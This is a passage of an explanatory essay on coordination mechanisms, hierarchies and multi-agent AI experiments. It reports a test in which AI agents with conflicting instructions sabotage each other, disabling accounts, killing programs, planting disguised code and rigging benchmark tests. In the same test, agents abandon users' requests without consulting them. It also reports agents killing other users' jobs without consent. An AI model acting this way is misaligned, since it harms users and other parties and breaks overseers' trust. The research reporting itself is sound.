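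To fix the toll in advance, the authority has to know the best split, and therefore how many people want to travel and where. It doesn't need to know this if the toll varies with traffic. Suppose drivers on the short road pay for *x* hours of harm whenever a share *x* of drivers use it. Their travel time and toll then add up to the equivalent of 2*x* hours, which equals the long road's one hour at *x* = 1/2. Setting each road's toll requires only that road's traffic count and delay curve, and nobody has to direct any driver. Somebody still has to choose the formula, estimate what an hour is worth to drivers, and have the power to charge them. The calculation is harder when drivers value time differently.

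An authority can also control just part of the traffic. For parallel roads, Roughgarden proved that an authority directing a share *s* of the drivers can always keep total travel time within 1/*s* times the minimum possible. Directing half of them well therefore keeps total travel time to at most double the minimum, even when selfish routing alone would have no such limit. This guarantee does not extend to all networks.

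### Why a team can't just share what it makes

A toll works when somebody can observe who used the road, but in many teams outsiders can see only what the group produced. Suppose each hour a member works adds $20 to the team's output, and working *h* hours costs that member *h*² dollars' worth of effort. The team does best when everyone works 10 hours, with each member adding $200 of output for $100 worth of effort.

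If two members split the output equally, each keeps $10 of the $20 that an extra hour of their work produces. Each stops after five hours and gains $75 instead of $100. With ten members, each keeps $2 per extra hour, stops after one hour and gains $19.

Holmström (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that no sharing rule makes the best effort levels stable when effort is hidden, members care only about their average pay and their effort, and the shares always add up to exactly what the team produced.

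Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives the intuition. Suppose everybody in a team of ten is working the best amount, and one member slacks off just enough to reduce output by $1. At that point the last bit of effort costs about as much as it produces, so the slacker saves about $1 of effort. To deter this, the rule must cut the slacker's pay by at least $1, but nobody knows who slacked, so it must cut all ten members' pay by that much. Total pay then has to fall by at least $10 when output has fallen by only $1, which is impossible if the shares must add up to the output.

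A team can reach the efficient level of effort if someone outside it can keep the output that isn't paid to the members. In the two-person team, the best efforts produce $400. An owner could pay each member $150 if output reaches $400 and nothing if it falls short. Each member then gains $50 by working 10 hours and would lose the whole bonus by working less. The owner keeps the other $100. Holmström thought this gave an advantage to firms whose owners are partly separate from their workers over partnerships that divide everything among the members.

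The owner doesn't have to watch anybody work, but to choose the target, they have to know what the best efforts would produce, which depends on every member's effort costs. The scheme also has a second stable outcome in which nobody works, because one member alone would need 20 hours, costing $400 of effort, to earn $150. The owner also has a poor incentive, because they would make more from an output of $399 than from $400.

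Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, found that such schemes don't generally produce the best levels of effort when members dislike risk. But that dislike makes a different scheme possible, which he called a "massacre" contract: when output is low, it punishes every member but one. The contract pays out exactly what the team makes, and it can produce the best levels of effort in a wider range of cases than any other contract that does so.

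### Rewarding what each agent adds

Developers who train AI agents can easily get around Holmström's theorem by giving every agent the whole team's result as its reward, so that each one counts the full benefit of what it does. This is possible because a training reward is only a number and doesn't come out of the team's earnings.

Agents that are all rewarded with the team total have difficulty learning. Suppose 100 agents each produce an amount that varies by about 1 unit from round to round, independently of the others. The total varies by about 10 units, so an agent that finds a way to produce one more unit will hardly notice the difference in its reward. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* gives this as a reason why such rewards often work poorly in practice.

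David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer proposed rewarding each agent for what it adds. If *G* is the team's result, agent *i* receives

*G*(everyone's actions) − *G*(the same actions, with *i*'s set to zero).

They named this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him. Agent *i* cannot change the second term, so its action raises its reward only if it raises the team's result, and by the same amount. In the example with 100 agents, the subtraction also removes the variation caused by the other 99. If an agent's action influences what others do later, *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* requires setting those effects to zero as well.

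This reward has the same effect as the toll on the two roads. The 500th driver on the short road adds 0.999 hours to the total, counting that driver's own journey and the delay to others. The 501st adds 1.001 hours. A driver on the long road adds exactly one hour. Drivers who want to add as little as possible will therefore put 500 cars on each road.

The agent's reward stays aligned with the team's whatever is subtracted, as long as the agent can't affect the subtracted term. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* describes another version, the "aristocrat utility", which compares the agent's action with its average action instead of with no action. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that in general no reward can both match the team's goal and depend only on the agent's own move, so some noise from other agents' moves usually remains.

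Whoever computes these rewards has to know what every agent did and be able to work out what the result would have been without each one. This is often feasible in a simulation, where the developer has a full log and can recalculate the score. It is much harder in a company, where Holmström's observer saw only the total. The method has to be designed centrally, but the agents need only their own rewards, and nobody has to direct them once training is over.

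The method can also cost more than the team earns if the rewards are real money. An engine and a car body that are worth $10 together and nothing apart each add $10, so their makers would receive $20 in total. The method also doesn't help a team that is stuck on the old data format described in the previous section, because an agent that switches to the new format alone still lowers both the team's result and its own reward.

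### Rules that users make for themselves

Tolls and contribution rewards both rely on an authority that can measure behaviour and charge or pay for it. Many villages have shared pastures, forests and fishing grounds for generations with little help from such an authority. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared cases that lasted with cases that failed, and in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she listed eight features that the lasting ones tended to share.

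1. It is clear who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in line with what they put in.
3. Most people who live under the rules can take part in changing them.
4. The people who check for cheating are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start small and rise for serious or repeated offences.
6. Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
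7. The government accepts the users' right to organise.
8. In large systems, small groups sit inside bigger ones.

One of her cases is the coastal fishery at Alanya in Turkey, where about a hundred fishers used to fight over the best places to set their nets. Over more than a decade of trial and error, they worked out a rota. Each September they list the usable sites, spaced so that one net doesn't block the fish from the next, and draw lots for starting sites. Every boat then moves one site east each day until January, and one site west each day from January until May. This rotation gives everybody a turn at the good sites as the fish migrate along the coast.

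The rota needs very little policing, because a fisher who takes a good site on the wrong day will meet the person whose turn it is, who has every reason to be there and to complain. The fishers already knew what the rules depended on, such as where the fish run and how far apart nets must be, and an official would have had to collect this knowledge from them. They didn't need an outside designer, although they did agree on the rules together before each season and gave a copy of the list to the mayor and the local police.

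The Alanya rules share out fishing sites but don't cap the number of boats or the total catch, and Ostrom rated the arrangement as fragile. Her eight features are patterns she found by comparing cases. They are good evidence that communities can govern a shared resource without a private owner or a state manager, but they don't guarantee that a group that adopts all eight will succeed.

### A fishery run by AI agents

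For decades, business students have played Fishbanks, a game in which companies fish the same waters. The teams usually fish the stock to collapse within a few rounds. Chopra (2026), in *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, reports an MIT Media Lab version with six identical AI agents, each trying to maximise its own catch over 35 rounds.

The experiment varied only how the agents coordinated. In one setting, they told each other their decisions and their reasons. In the other, they used the Ripple Effect Protocol, in which each agent also sends its neighbours a "sensitivity", a statement of how its decision would change if conditions did. An agent might report that it could fish less if the others did too. Software running beside each agent combines the sensitivities from its neighbours and adjusts a few shared variables, which feed into that agent's next decision.

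| After 35 rounds | Decisions and reasons | Ripple Effect Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Fish left | 29 | 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

Both groups overfished at the start and drove the stock from about 2,500 to under 200. In the group that shared only decisions and reasons, most agents eventually cut back, but at different times, so whenever the stock began to recover, one of them fished it down again. The agents with the protocol cut back together, and the stock recovered repeatedly.

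Chopra doesn't report the number of runs or name the model, so it is hard to say how reliable the gap is. An earlier test was less encouraging. *Ripple Effect Protocol* (Chopra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) ran 12 agents through eight seasons five times, using the older model Claude 3 Haiku. The protocol kept the stock above a danger level for two seasons longer, but the stock still collapsed.

Chopra attributes the recovery to better timing, but the protocol may also have helped by giving the agents a shared target. In the 2025 version, the shared variables for the fishery were "sustainable quotas", so the protocol's designers had already decided centrally what the agents should converge on, even though no agent was in charge.

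The protocol also lacks the enforcement that the fishers provide at Alanya. Chopra and colleagues assume that agents are cooperative and report their sensitivities honestly. An agent that promised restraint and then sent out every boat would profit from the others' caution and go unpunished.

### Three agents and one codebase

Unlike the fishing companies, which could all gain from restraint, the agents in a test by Anthropic had incompatible instructions. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same Python program and told each to convert it to a different language. At first, none knew that the others existed. Each run lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 per model.

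All the models it tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage each other. Agents disabled their rivals' accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the rivals' programs, and planted code disguised as another agent's work. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent locking the others out, or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. The agents typically cleaned up their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

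More capable agents weren't reliably gentler. Agents running Mythos models often locked the other agents out before negotiating. All three agents in a run were copies of one model, which may help them guess what the others will accept, so a truce between agents from different developers could be harder to reach.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents made their own rule: they held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program, and the losers withdrew. This was an easy way to settle a dispute, much like the sixth item on Ostrom's list, but it was not entirely fair. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The losing agents also gave up what their users had asked for without consulting them, although the choice of language belonged to the users. No rule could have satisfied all three users, so a truce could only save the effort of fighting.

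### One agent each, or one for everybody

Most everyday conflicts are milder than this and have a sensible compromise. Paliskara and colleagues built 77 scenarios of that kind in four environments and are releasing 74 of them as a benchmark called MAMUBench. They compared a single coordinator agent that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. They usually ran each scenario 20 times in each arrangement, with up to five models.

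In the first environment, 4 to 16 researchers share a token budget that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each want a fix merged before a release, but there isn't time to merge every fix. In the third, urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so each booking means rescheduling a routine patient. In the fourth, friends place a group food order or book a trip together, and one of them has a particular request. The separate agents did worse in all four environments. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents could message each other.

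| Environment | What the score measures | Coordinator | Separate agents | What helped the separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| Release queue | Value of merged fixes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% | A stated order of priority |
| Clinic | Urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | Stricter booking instructions |
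| Group orders | Orders that honour the request | About twice the teams' rate | | A block on ordering with unread messages |

With the token budget, many agents did nothing at all, whereas the usual worry about conflicting goals is that agents will take too much. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%, and the share of GPT-5.6-sol agents fell from 82% to 25%. The GPT and Qwen agents killed or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so a designer who looked only at the group's total might encourage it.

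Adding a lead agent improved the Claude teams at every size, even when the lead could only give advice. When leads were told to rank jobs by value, teams of 4 and 8 outperformed the coordinator, but the largest teams did not. In the release queue, agents did not need a lead once they knew the order of priority. Opus 5 agents given that order reached about 97% of the best possible value. Sonnet 5 agents did equally well if they were also told to drop the last fix.

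The clinic mostly had a different problem. Opus 5 agents often booked the urgent patient for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment, and Sonnet 5 agents offered a waiting list or advice. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one Opus 5 agent had all of them by the end in 80% of the missed cases, but the patient still didn't get an appointment. Instructions to book the same day, act on information from relatives and finish before ending the call raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. The coordinator reached 84.3%, but it did not have those instructions.

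Private messages didn't help much at the clinic either. With four of the five models, agents that could not message each other did as well as or better than agents that could. With Opus 5, agents succeeded 81.0% of the time without messages and 69.5% with them. Agents without messages could still read and write shared patient notes, so they were coordinating through traces, much as termites do.

In the group orders, agents nearly always sent the message about the special request, but the agent placing the order had it in view only 47% to 67% of the time, because messages arrived while it was busy and it ordered without them. To test fixes, Paliskara and colleagues reran the orders that had failed. Opus 5 honoured the request in 45.5% of plain reruns, in 47.4% when only a lead could place the order, and in 73.1% when the ordering software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.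 Using a lead had worked for the token budget, where the agents lacked a priority, but it made little difference here because the problem was late messages.

These results are weaker evidence about conflicting goals than they might seem. The coordinator received every user's request, while each separate agent started with only one, so the gap also reflects divided information, which the previous section covers. In the budget scenarios, the researchers assigned each job a value but told the agents only about deadlines and consequences. An agent that defended its user's minor job lowered the group's score by doing what that user asked. AI judges also decided what counted as consent, and nobody checked their decisions against human ones.

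A single agent for everybody isn't always an option either, since people may not want to share an agent with strangers or rivals. Serving everybody with one agent also gets harder as the group grows. *Org-Agent* (2026) tested this with GPT-4o-mini, an older model. An ordinary agent's score fell by 1.75 points for each extra user on a queueing task and by 4.58 on arranging meetings, while a version designed for groups lost 0.35 and 1.67.

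## Hierarchies: what a centre saves and what it costs

A single agent that serves every user is a small version of a hierarchy such as a company, where people mostly do what managers ask and prices play little part. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, observed that workers move from one department to another because somebody orders them to. He asked why firms existed at all if, as economists had argued, prices could coordinate a whole economy.

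### Why firms exist

Coase's answer was that using a market has a cost, because buyers have to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Such a contract is most useful when the employer knows there will be work over the next year but can't yet say what it will be.

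Suppose a magazine needs 200 small design jobs a year, and finding a designer and agreeing a price takes $15 of an editor's time per job, or $3,000 in total. If hiring a designer costs $500 and directing them takes $1,500 of the editor's time, employing one saves $1,000 a year.

Coase then asked why one giant firm doesn't produce everything. He thought that as a firm grows, each extra transaction becomes harder to organise, and managers make more mistakes about where to use people and equipment. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction costs as much as leaving it to the market or another firm. This also explains how planning can exist inside a market economy. Firms form voluntarily, and one that plans too much can go back to buying on the market, whereas a government can impose its plan on a whole industry.

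The American economist Oliver Williamson developed Coase's idea by arguing that a transaction is more likely to belong inside a firm when one side has to invest in something that is worth little to anybody else. Suppose a supplier must spend $100,000 on a mould that fits only one carmaker's doors, and making the doors will cost another $50,000. The carmaker promises to pay $160,000. Once the mould exists, the carmaker can cut its offer to $60,000, and the supplier will do better to accept than to scrap the mould. A supplier who expects this won't make the mould. Economists call this problem hold-up, and it disappears if one company owns both the mould and the car factory.

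### Grouping tasks that depend on each other

A firm that brings work inside still has to divide it up. Herbert Simon described a useful concept for this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He called a system "nearly decomposable" if its parts interact strongly within groups and only weakly between them.

His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a few minutes. The rooms do affect each other over a day, but predicting this requires only each room's average temperature.

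For a designer, this means drawing group boundaries where few dependencies cross them, as Thompson thought organisations already did. Each group can then send the others a short summary of its progress.

A centre or a grouping can reduce the number of channels that agents need. Ten agents that all talk to each other need 45 channels, one for each pair. If one agent is the hub and the other nine talk only to it, they need nine. In the November proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 1,000 agents could have formed 499,500 pairs, but only 999 of those pairs included the lead.

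However, a hub doesn't necessarily reduce the number of messages. Suppose each pair of the ten agents has one message to exchange. Without a hub, each agent handles nine messages. If one agent acts as the hub, it has to receive and forward the 36 messages between the other agents, which makes 72, and handle nine of its own, for a total of 81. A hub saves work only if it can settle or shorten most of what it receives, or if the agents have little to tell each other.

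Grouping reduces this load. If the ten agents form two groups of five, with one channel between the groups, there are 21 channels and no agent has more than five. This works well only if the tasks are nearly decomposable. Otherwise, the channel between the groups becomes as crowded as the hub.

### Combining reports in parallel

A hierarchy can also combine information much faster than one person can. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, modelled managers as processors with limited capacity. He measured an organisation's efficiency by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to turn incoming information into a decision.

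Suppose head office needs the total of 1,000 sales reports, and a manager takes one step to add one number. A single manager needs 1,000 steps. If 100 managers work at the same time, each can add up ten reports in ten steps. They then pair off, and one manager in each pair adds the other's subtotal to their own. Repeating this reduces the 100 subtotals to 50, then 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and finally 1, which takes seven more steps, for a total of 17.

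| Managers | Steps until the total is ready | Additions by all managers together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 104 | 1,009 |
| 100 | 17 | 1,099 |
| 500 | 11 | 1,499 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 1,999 |

The first 100 managers make the job nearly 60 times faster for about 10% more work. Adding more managers soon stops helping. The job takes at least 11 steps with any number of managers, because each step can at most double the number of reports included in a subtotal.

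This method works for totals, maximums and other results that come out the same however the managers group the inputs. It doesn't work for tasks that need mutual adjustment, such as designing a car's engine and body. A group of peers could finish just as quickly by following the rule the managers need for who pairs with whom, so the speed doesn't come from anybody's authority.

### Passing only the hard problems upward

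In Radner's model, every report reaches the top in some form. In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a different kind of hierarchy, in which workers solve common problems themselves and pass up only those they can't solve. If the next layer can't solve a problem either, it passes the problem up again. The people with the rarest knowledge therefore spend their time only on problems that need it.

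Suppose 100 workers each face one problem an hour, and 80% of the problems are routine. Teaching someone to solve the routine problems costs $1,000, and teaching them the rest costs another $10,000. Training everybody in everything would cost $1.1 million. But if a specialist can solve five referred problems an hour, four specialists are enough for the 20 hard ones. The firm then spends $100,000 on training the workers and $44,000 on training the specialists, but also pays four more salaries.

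In Garicano's model, cheaper training leads workers to solve more problems themselves and refer fewer to managers, while cheaper communication leads them to learn less and refer more. AI could make both cheaper, so its effect on the number of managers is unclear. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) shows in a different model that AI can flatten a hierarchy. But this result comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it assumes that, once AI is available, a firm with more layers than it would need with human staff alone can remove one without raising its costs.

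Garicano's rule also depends on workers knowing which problems they can't solve. If they wrongly believe they have solved five of the 20 hard problems, the specialists never see those five. Overconfident AI agents, such as Gemini in the MarketBench tests, would probably make this mistake often.

A lead agent that splits every task and checks every result doesn't follow this rule, because it handles the easy work as well as the hard. It may run out of attention long before a manager who sees only the exceptions would.

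### Delay, lost detail and a single point of failure

Reports go out of date while managers are combining them. If each report has a 5% chance of becoming outdated in every step, only 42% are still correct after the 17 steps that 100 managers need to combine 1,000 reports. A branch manager who adds up ten local reports alone takes ten steps, and 60% are still correct at the end. The branch manager's information is therefore more current than head office's, though it covers less of the organisation.

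Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, weighed these effects against each other. Larger organisations gain by pooling different risks and sharing information and its costs, but lose because processing delays leave them relying on older information. *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation* found that a hierarchy can grow larger if it lets lower levels make some decisions, but delay and administrative costs still limit its size. When conditions change faster, the best hierarchy is smaller and leaves more decisions to its lower levels. Faster managers have the opposite effect. AI agents read and write very quickly, which on this account favours larger hierarchies, unless the agents also make their surroundings change faster.

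Summaries also leave things out. If one shop has 50 coats too many and another has 50 too few, a report of total stock shows nothing wrong. Instructions can lose detail on the way down too. *The Headless Firm* (Klein and Wieczorek, 2026) describes a 1967 model by Williamson in which each layer of managers passes on only a fraction of what those at the top intend. Williamson used this loss to explain why firms stop growing.

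A simplified version shows how this limits size. Suppose a worker who carried out the plan perfectly would produce $100 a day, each layer preserves 90% of that value, each manager has ten subordinates, and everybody earns $60 a day.

| Layers of managers | Workers | Output per worker | Pay per worker, with a share of the managers' | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $90.00 | $66.00 | $240 |
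| 2 | 100 | $81.00 | $66.60 | $1,440 |
| 3 | 1,000 | $72.90 | $66.66 | $6,240 |
| 4 | 10,000 | $65.61 | $66.67 | −$10,560 |

The most profitable firm has 1,000 workers. If each layer preserved 95% instead of 90%, it would have seven layers and ten million workers. That number is not a literal prediction, but it shows that a small improvement in how faithfully managers or AI agents pass on instructions could let an organisation grow much larger.

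A centre can also fail. If the lead of a ten-agent team fails, the other nine soon have nothing to do, whereas the failure of one peer stops about a tenth of the work. A backup lead helps if the two fail independently. If each is down 1% of the time, both are down only 0.01% of the time. But a backup that runs on the same model and reads the same notes may well repeat the lead's mistakes, and a mistaken instruction from the lead can affect every agent.

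### Who tells the truth to whom

Radner and Garicano assume in their models that everybody reports honestly. Division managers often have reasons not to, since their pay and careers may depend on their own division's results. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) took this into account and found that divisions with a greater need to coordinate don't necessarily have a greater need for somebody in charge of both. The contrary view is common. Kellogg Insight's 2008 summary of the paper, which has the same title, gives the example of US politicians who argued after the attacks of September 2001 that better coordination between intelligence agencies required a single director.

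Their model has two divisions, each of which sells its own version of a product. Manager 1 knows the design that local customers want, θ₁, and manager 2 knows θ₂. If the divisions choose designs *d*₁ and *d*₂, division 1 loses

(*d*₁ − θ₁)² + δ(*d*₁ − *d*₂)².

The first term is the cost of a design that doesn't suit local customers. The second is the cost of a mismatch between the two designs, and δ measures how much that matters. Division 2's loss has the same form. Each manager puts weight λ on their own division's profit and 1 − λ on the other's. A manager with λ = 1/2 cares equally about both, and one with λ = 1 cares only about their own.

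Under centralisation, both managers report to headquarters, which chooses both designs to maximise total profit. Under decentralisation, the managers report to each other, and then each chooses their own design. Nobody can check the reports in either case.

Managers have a reason to exaggerate under both systems. Suppose the average design is 0 and manager 1's customers want 10. If headquarters decides, it will compromise between the two divisions, so manager 1 claims a higher number to end up nearer 10. If the managers decide for themselves, manager 1 exaggerates to manager 2 in the hope of pulling the other design closer. Listeners expect this, so the managers can credibly convey only a range, not an exact number. The further local tastes are from the average, the wider the range has to be.

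When coordination becomes more important, headquarters compromises more, so the managers have more reason to exaggerate to it. But manager 1 has less need to exaggerate to manager 2, who now has their own reason to match manager 1's design and so pays more attention to manager 1's report.

The table applies the formulas of Alonso and colleagues to two kinds of manager. The third and fourth columns show what a manager would like the listener to believe when the manager's customers want 10. As a benchmark for the losses, using the average design everywhere, whatever customers want, would cost $10,000.

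| Weight on own division (λ) | Importance of coordination (δ) | Would like headquarters to believe | Would like the other manager to believe | Loss if centralised | Loss if decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 10.3 | 14.1 | $1,507 | $1,458 |
| 0.6 | 1 | 11.3 | 12.6 | $4,214 | $4,196 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 11.7 | 12.2 | $4,860 | $4,856 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 10.8 | 52.1 | $1,635 | $1,550 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 14.2 | 23.9 | $4,539 | $4,784 |
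| 0.9 | 3 | 16.2 | 20.1 | $5,222 | $5,420 |

Managers always report more accurately to headquarters than to each other, because headquarters cares about both divisions. But headquarters knows only what they report, while each manager already knows their own customers and needs the other's report only to predict the other division's design.

With λ = 0.6, decentralisation does better in every row. Alonso and colleagues proved that it does better for any λ between 1/2 and 17/28 (about 0.61), however much coordination matters. When managers are more selfish than that, centralisation does better once coordination matters enough.

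However, the advantage can be tiny. With λ = 0.6 and δ = 3, decentralisation saves $4 out of almost $5,000, and the saving approaches zero as δ grows. The proof is a good reason to reject the rule that strong dependencies always need a centre, but it does little to justify removing one that already works.

General Motors in the 1920s is one of their examples of coordination without central control. Its president, Alfred Sloan, left each division's manager in charge but set up committees where the divisions could exchange information. The engineers' committee mostly worked as a seminar and took no authority away from the divisions.

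The result also depends on headquarters being unable to commit in advance to how it will use the reports. If it could commit, a suitable rule would let centralisation do at least as well as decentralisation, because managers would have less to gain by exaggerating. Company bosses find such promises hard to keep, but a developer can write the rule into the software that runs a team of AI agents, so this argument for decentralisation is weaker for AI teams than for companies. If the agents share one goal, λ is 1/2 and the two systems perform equally well in this model. The choice between them then depends on factors the model omits, such as delay and breakdowns.

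### How large an AI organisation could grow

If AI agents lose less information than people do when working together, firms made up of them might grow much larger. In the Google DeepMind paper *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) work out when this would happen. They distinguish how well agents do tasks such as coding or writing (competence) from how well they work with others (coordination).

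In their main example, a firm with *m* workers produces, per worker,

*L* × e^(1.75*m*/(1 + *m*)) × (1 + *m*)^*y* × 1/(1 + *m*).

Here *L* is the firm's competence and *y* is its workers' average coordination ability. The second factor is the gain from dividing the work, which is large at first and then levels off. The third is what workers gain by building on each other's output, and the last is what they lose by splitting their attention among more colleagues.

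To find the best size, take the logarithm and see how it changes as *m* grows. Dividing up the work adds 1.75/(1 + *m*)² per extra worker, while the last two factors together subtract (1 − *y*)/(1 + *m*). These are equal when

*m* = 1.75/(1 − *y*) − 1.

The firm's best size does not depend on how competent its workers are. If every worker became twice as good at coding and writing, the firm would produce twice as much at the same size. Better coordination does change the best size, and the effect grows as *y* gets close to 1. The table gives output per worker as a multiple of *L*.

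| Coordination (*y*) | Best size | Output per worker at best size | With 100 workers | With 10,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 | 2.76 | 1.78 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 16.5 | 3.91 | 3.56 | 2.29 |
| 0.97 | 57.3 | 4.94 | 4.92 | 4.36 |
| 1 | None | – | 5.66 | 5.75 |
| 1.05 | None | – | 7.12 | 9.12 |

At *y* = 1, the gain from building on colleagues' work cancels the loss from splitting attention. Output per worker keeps rising with size but never passes about 5.75 times *L*, so a firm of 10,000 produces hardly any more per worker than one of 1,000. When *y* is above 1, output per worker has no ceiling, and a bigger firm always produces noticeably more per worker.

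Imas and colleagues call AI above this threshold "supercooperative". They prove that as the market grows without limit, a single firm comes to supply almost all of it. Below the threshold, each firm's share shrinks towards zero. The proof doesn't cover *y* = 1 exactly.

In the model, a worker who is bad at the work itself can still be valuable. Three programmers and three writers, each with *y* = 0.75, produce about 83 units together. A seventh person has *y* = 0.97 but is poor at both jobs and would produce little more than 2 units alone. When she joins, the firm's output rises to 91.

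AI agents could coordinate better than people because copies of one model can hand over a complete record of their work and can all pursue the same objective. But Imas and colleagues cite measurements that put today's AI teams well below the threshold.

The prediction of a giant firm depends mostly on the assumption that a very large firm's output follows a fixed power of its size, so that *y* in the example stays the same however large the firm gets. If *y* were 1.02 for a firm of 1,000 agents but fell to 0.98 for a firm of a million, growth would eventually stop paying, and tests on teams of a few hundred wouldn't reveal it. Brooks's and Williamson's reasons for expecting large organisations to struggle are also reasons to doubt that *y* would stay constant. The model also assumes that the firm can rent any number of AI copies at the same price and that customers will buy what they make.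 Imas and colleagues themselves expect regulation, competition between AI providers and limited capacity to hinder such growth.

Even if such a firm emerged, it wouldn't necessarily have a boss. The model doesn't include how a firm organises itself, so the workers could be helpers under a lead agent or peers with a shared database.

### The case for smaller firms

Klein and Wieczorek argue that AI will make many firms smaller. They founded a company that builds infrastructure for business AI agents, and they disclose this as a conflict of interest. In their "headless firm", users state what they want through a personalised interface, and many small specialised providers compete to do the work. A thin layer of shared protocols between the interface and the providers passes on requests and checks the results.

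Their argument begins with the work of connecting software. If 100 providers each need a custom connection to every other, there are 4,950 connections to maintain. If each connects once to a shared protocol, there are only 100. A hub would reduce the number about as much, but the protocol does so through central design and doesn't need a manager.

Somebody still has to check the results. For a task that involves *k* providers, Klein and Wieczorek model the cost of checking as

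*bk*^γ + *dqk*².

The first term covers checks on each provider's work alone. Klein and Wieczorek assume that γ is below 1, because providers can share many of the same tests. The second term covers checks that the parts fit together, and *q* is the share of providers whose work has to fit with the others'. If γ is 0.5, going from 5 providers to 20 doubles the first term but multiplies the second by 16. The headless firm therefore needs little checking only when *q* is small, or in Simon's terms, when the work is nearly decomposable. Klein and Wieczorek accept that such a firm wouldn't suit safety-critical control systems or a bank's core ledger.

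They acknowledge that AI could also make it cheaper to coordinate work inside a large firm. They think the effect on firm size will depend on how quickly knowledge changes. If keeping up with tax law costs $1 million a year, a firm that does it alone pays the whole amount, while a specialist with 200 clients can charge each little more than $5,000. They therefore expect smaller firms in fields such as law, medicine and software, and larger ones in logistics and manufacturing, where methods are more stable.

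The theory's weakest part is its assumption that γ is below 1, which the paper has no data to test. The firm also may not stay headless, because the paper predicts that a few very large companies will run the shared layer. If one of them comes to control providers' identities, reputations and prices, it becomes a new centre.

Coase had already seen that one invention could make firms either larger or smaller. The telephone makes it easier to manage distant employees, which favours larger firms, but it also makes it easier to buy from distant suppliers, which favours smaller ones. Imas and colleagues concentrate on the cost of managing, while Klein and Wieczorek think the cost of buying will fall faster in fast-changing fields, but neither paper measures both.

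The size of today's AI companies doesn't settle the disagreement. Imas and colleagues cite evidence that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than others founded at the same time. That fits both the headless firm and their own model, in which AI has become more competent but not yet good at coordination. They also count AI agents as part of a firm's size, so a startup with ten employees and 5,000 agents would be a large firm. On Coase's definition, the agents belong to the startup if it directs them, so agents that take instructions from its own lead agent are inside the firm, while a provider that sells it a finished result is outside.

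## Experiments comparing central and decentralised teams of AI agents

Imas and colleagues predict giant AI firms, which would depend on agents working well together. Since late 2025, researchers have tested more directly how well agents do this by giving the same tasks to a single agent, a team with a lead agent and a team of peers.

### Five ways to organise the same models

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the broadest comparison. They took nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and organised them in five ways:

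- One agent does the whole task.
- Independent agents each attempt the task without talking to each other, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
- A lead agent hands out parts of the task over several rounds and combines the results.
- A peer team debates in rounds, with every agent able to message every other.
- A hybrid team has a lead agent, but its workers can also message each other.

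The table gives the single agent's success rate on five sets of tasks and how much three kinds of team changed it. The changes are relative, so the peer team's gain of 9.2% on web research is a rise from 31.8% to 34.7%.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent | Peer team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
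| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

Every kind of team did badly at crafting, including the hybrid, which scored 39.1% lower than a single agent. Crafting is sequential and often short. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, puts six blocks of diorite in the grid and crafts the wall. A lead agent split this among three agents. One researched the recipe, another checked the inventory, which all of them could already see, and a third crafted the wall. Their messages used up computation that the work needed.

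Financial analysis is much easier to divide among agents. One can read the news while another goes through company filings and a third looks at operations. A single agent working through the same sources in order covered them less well.

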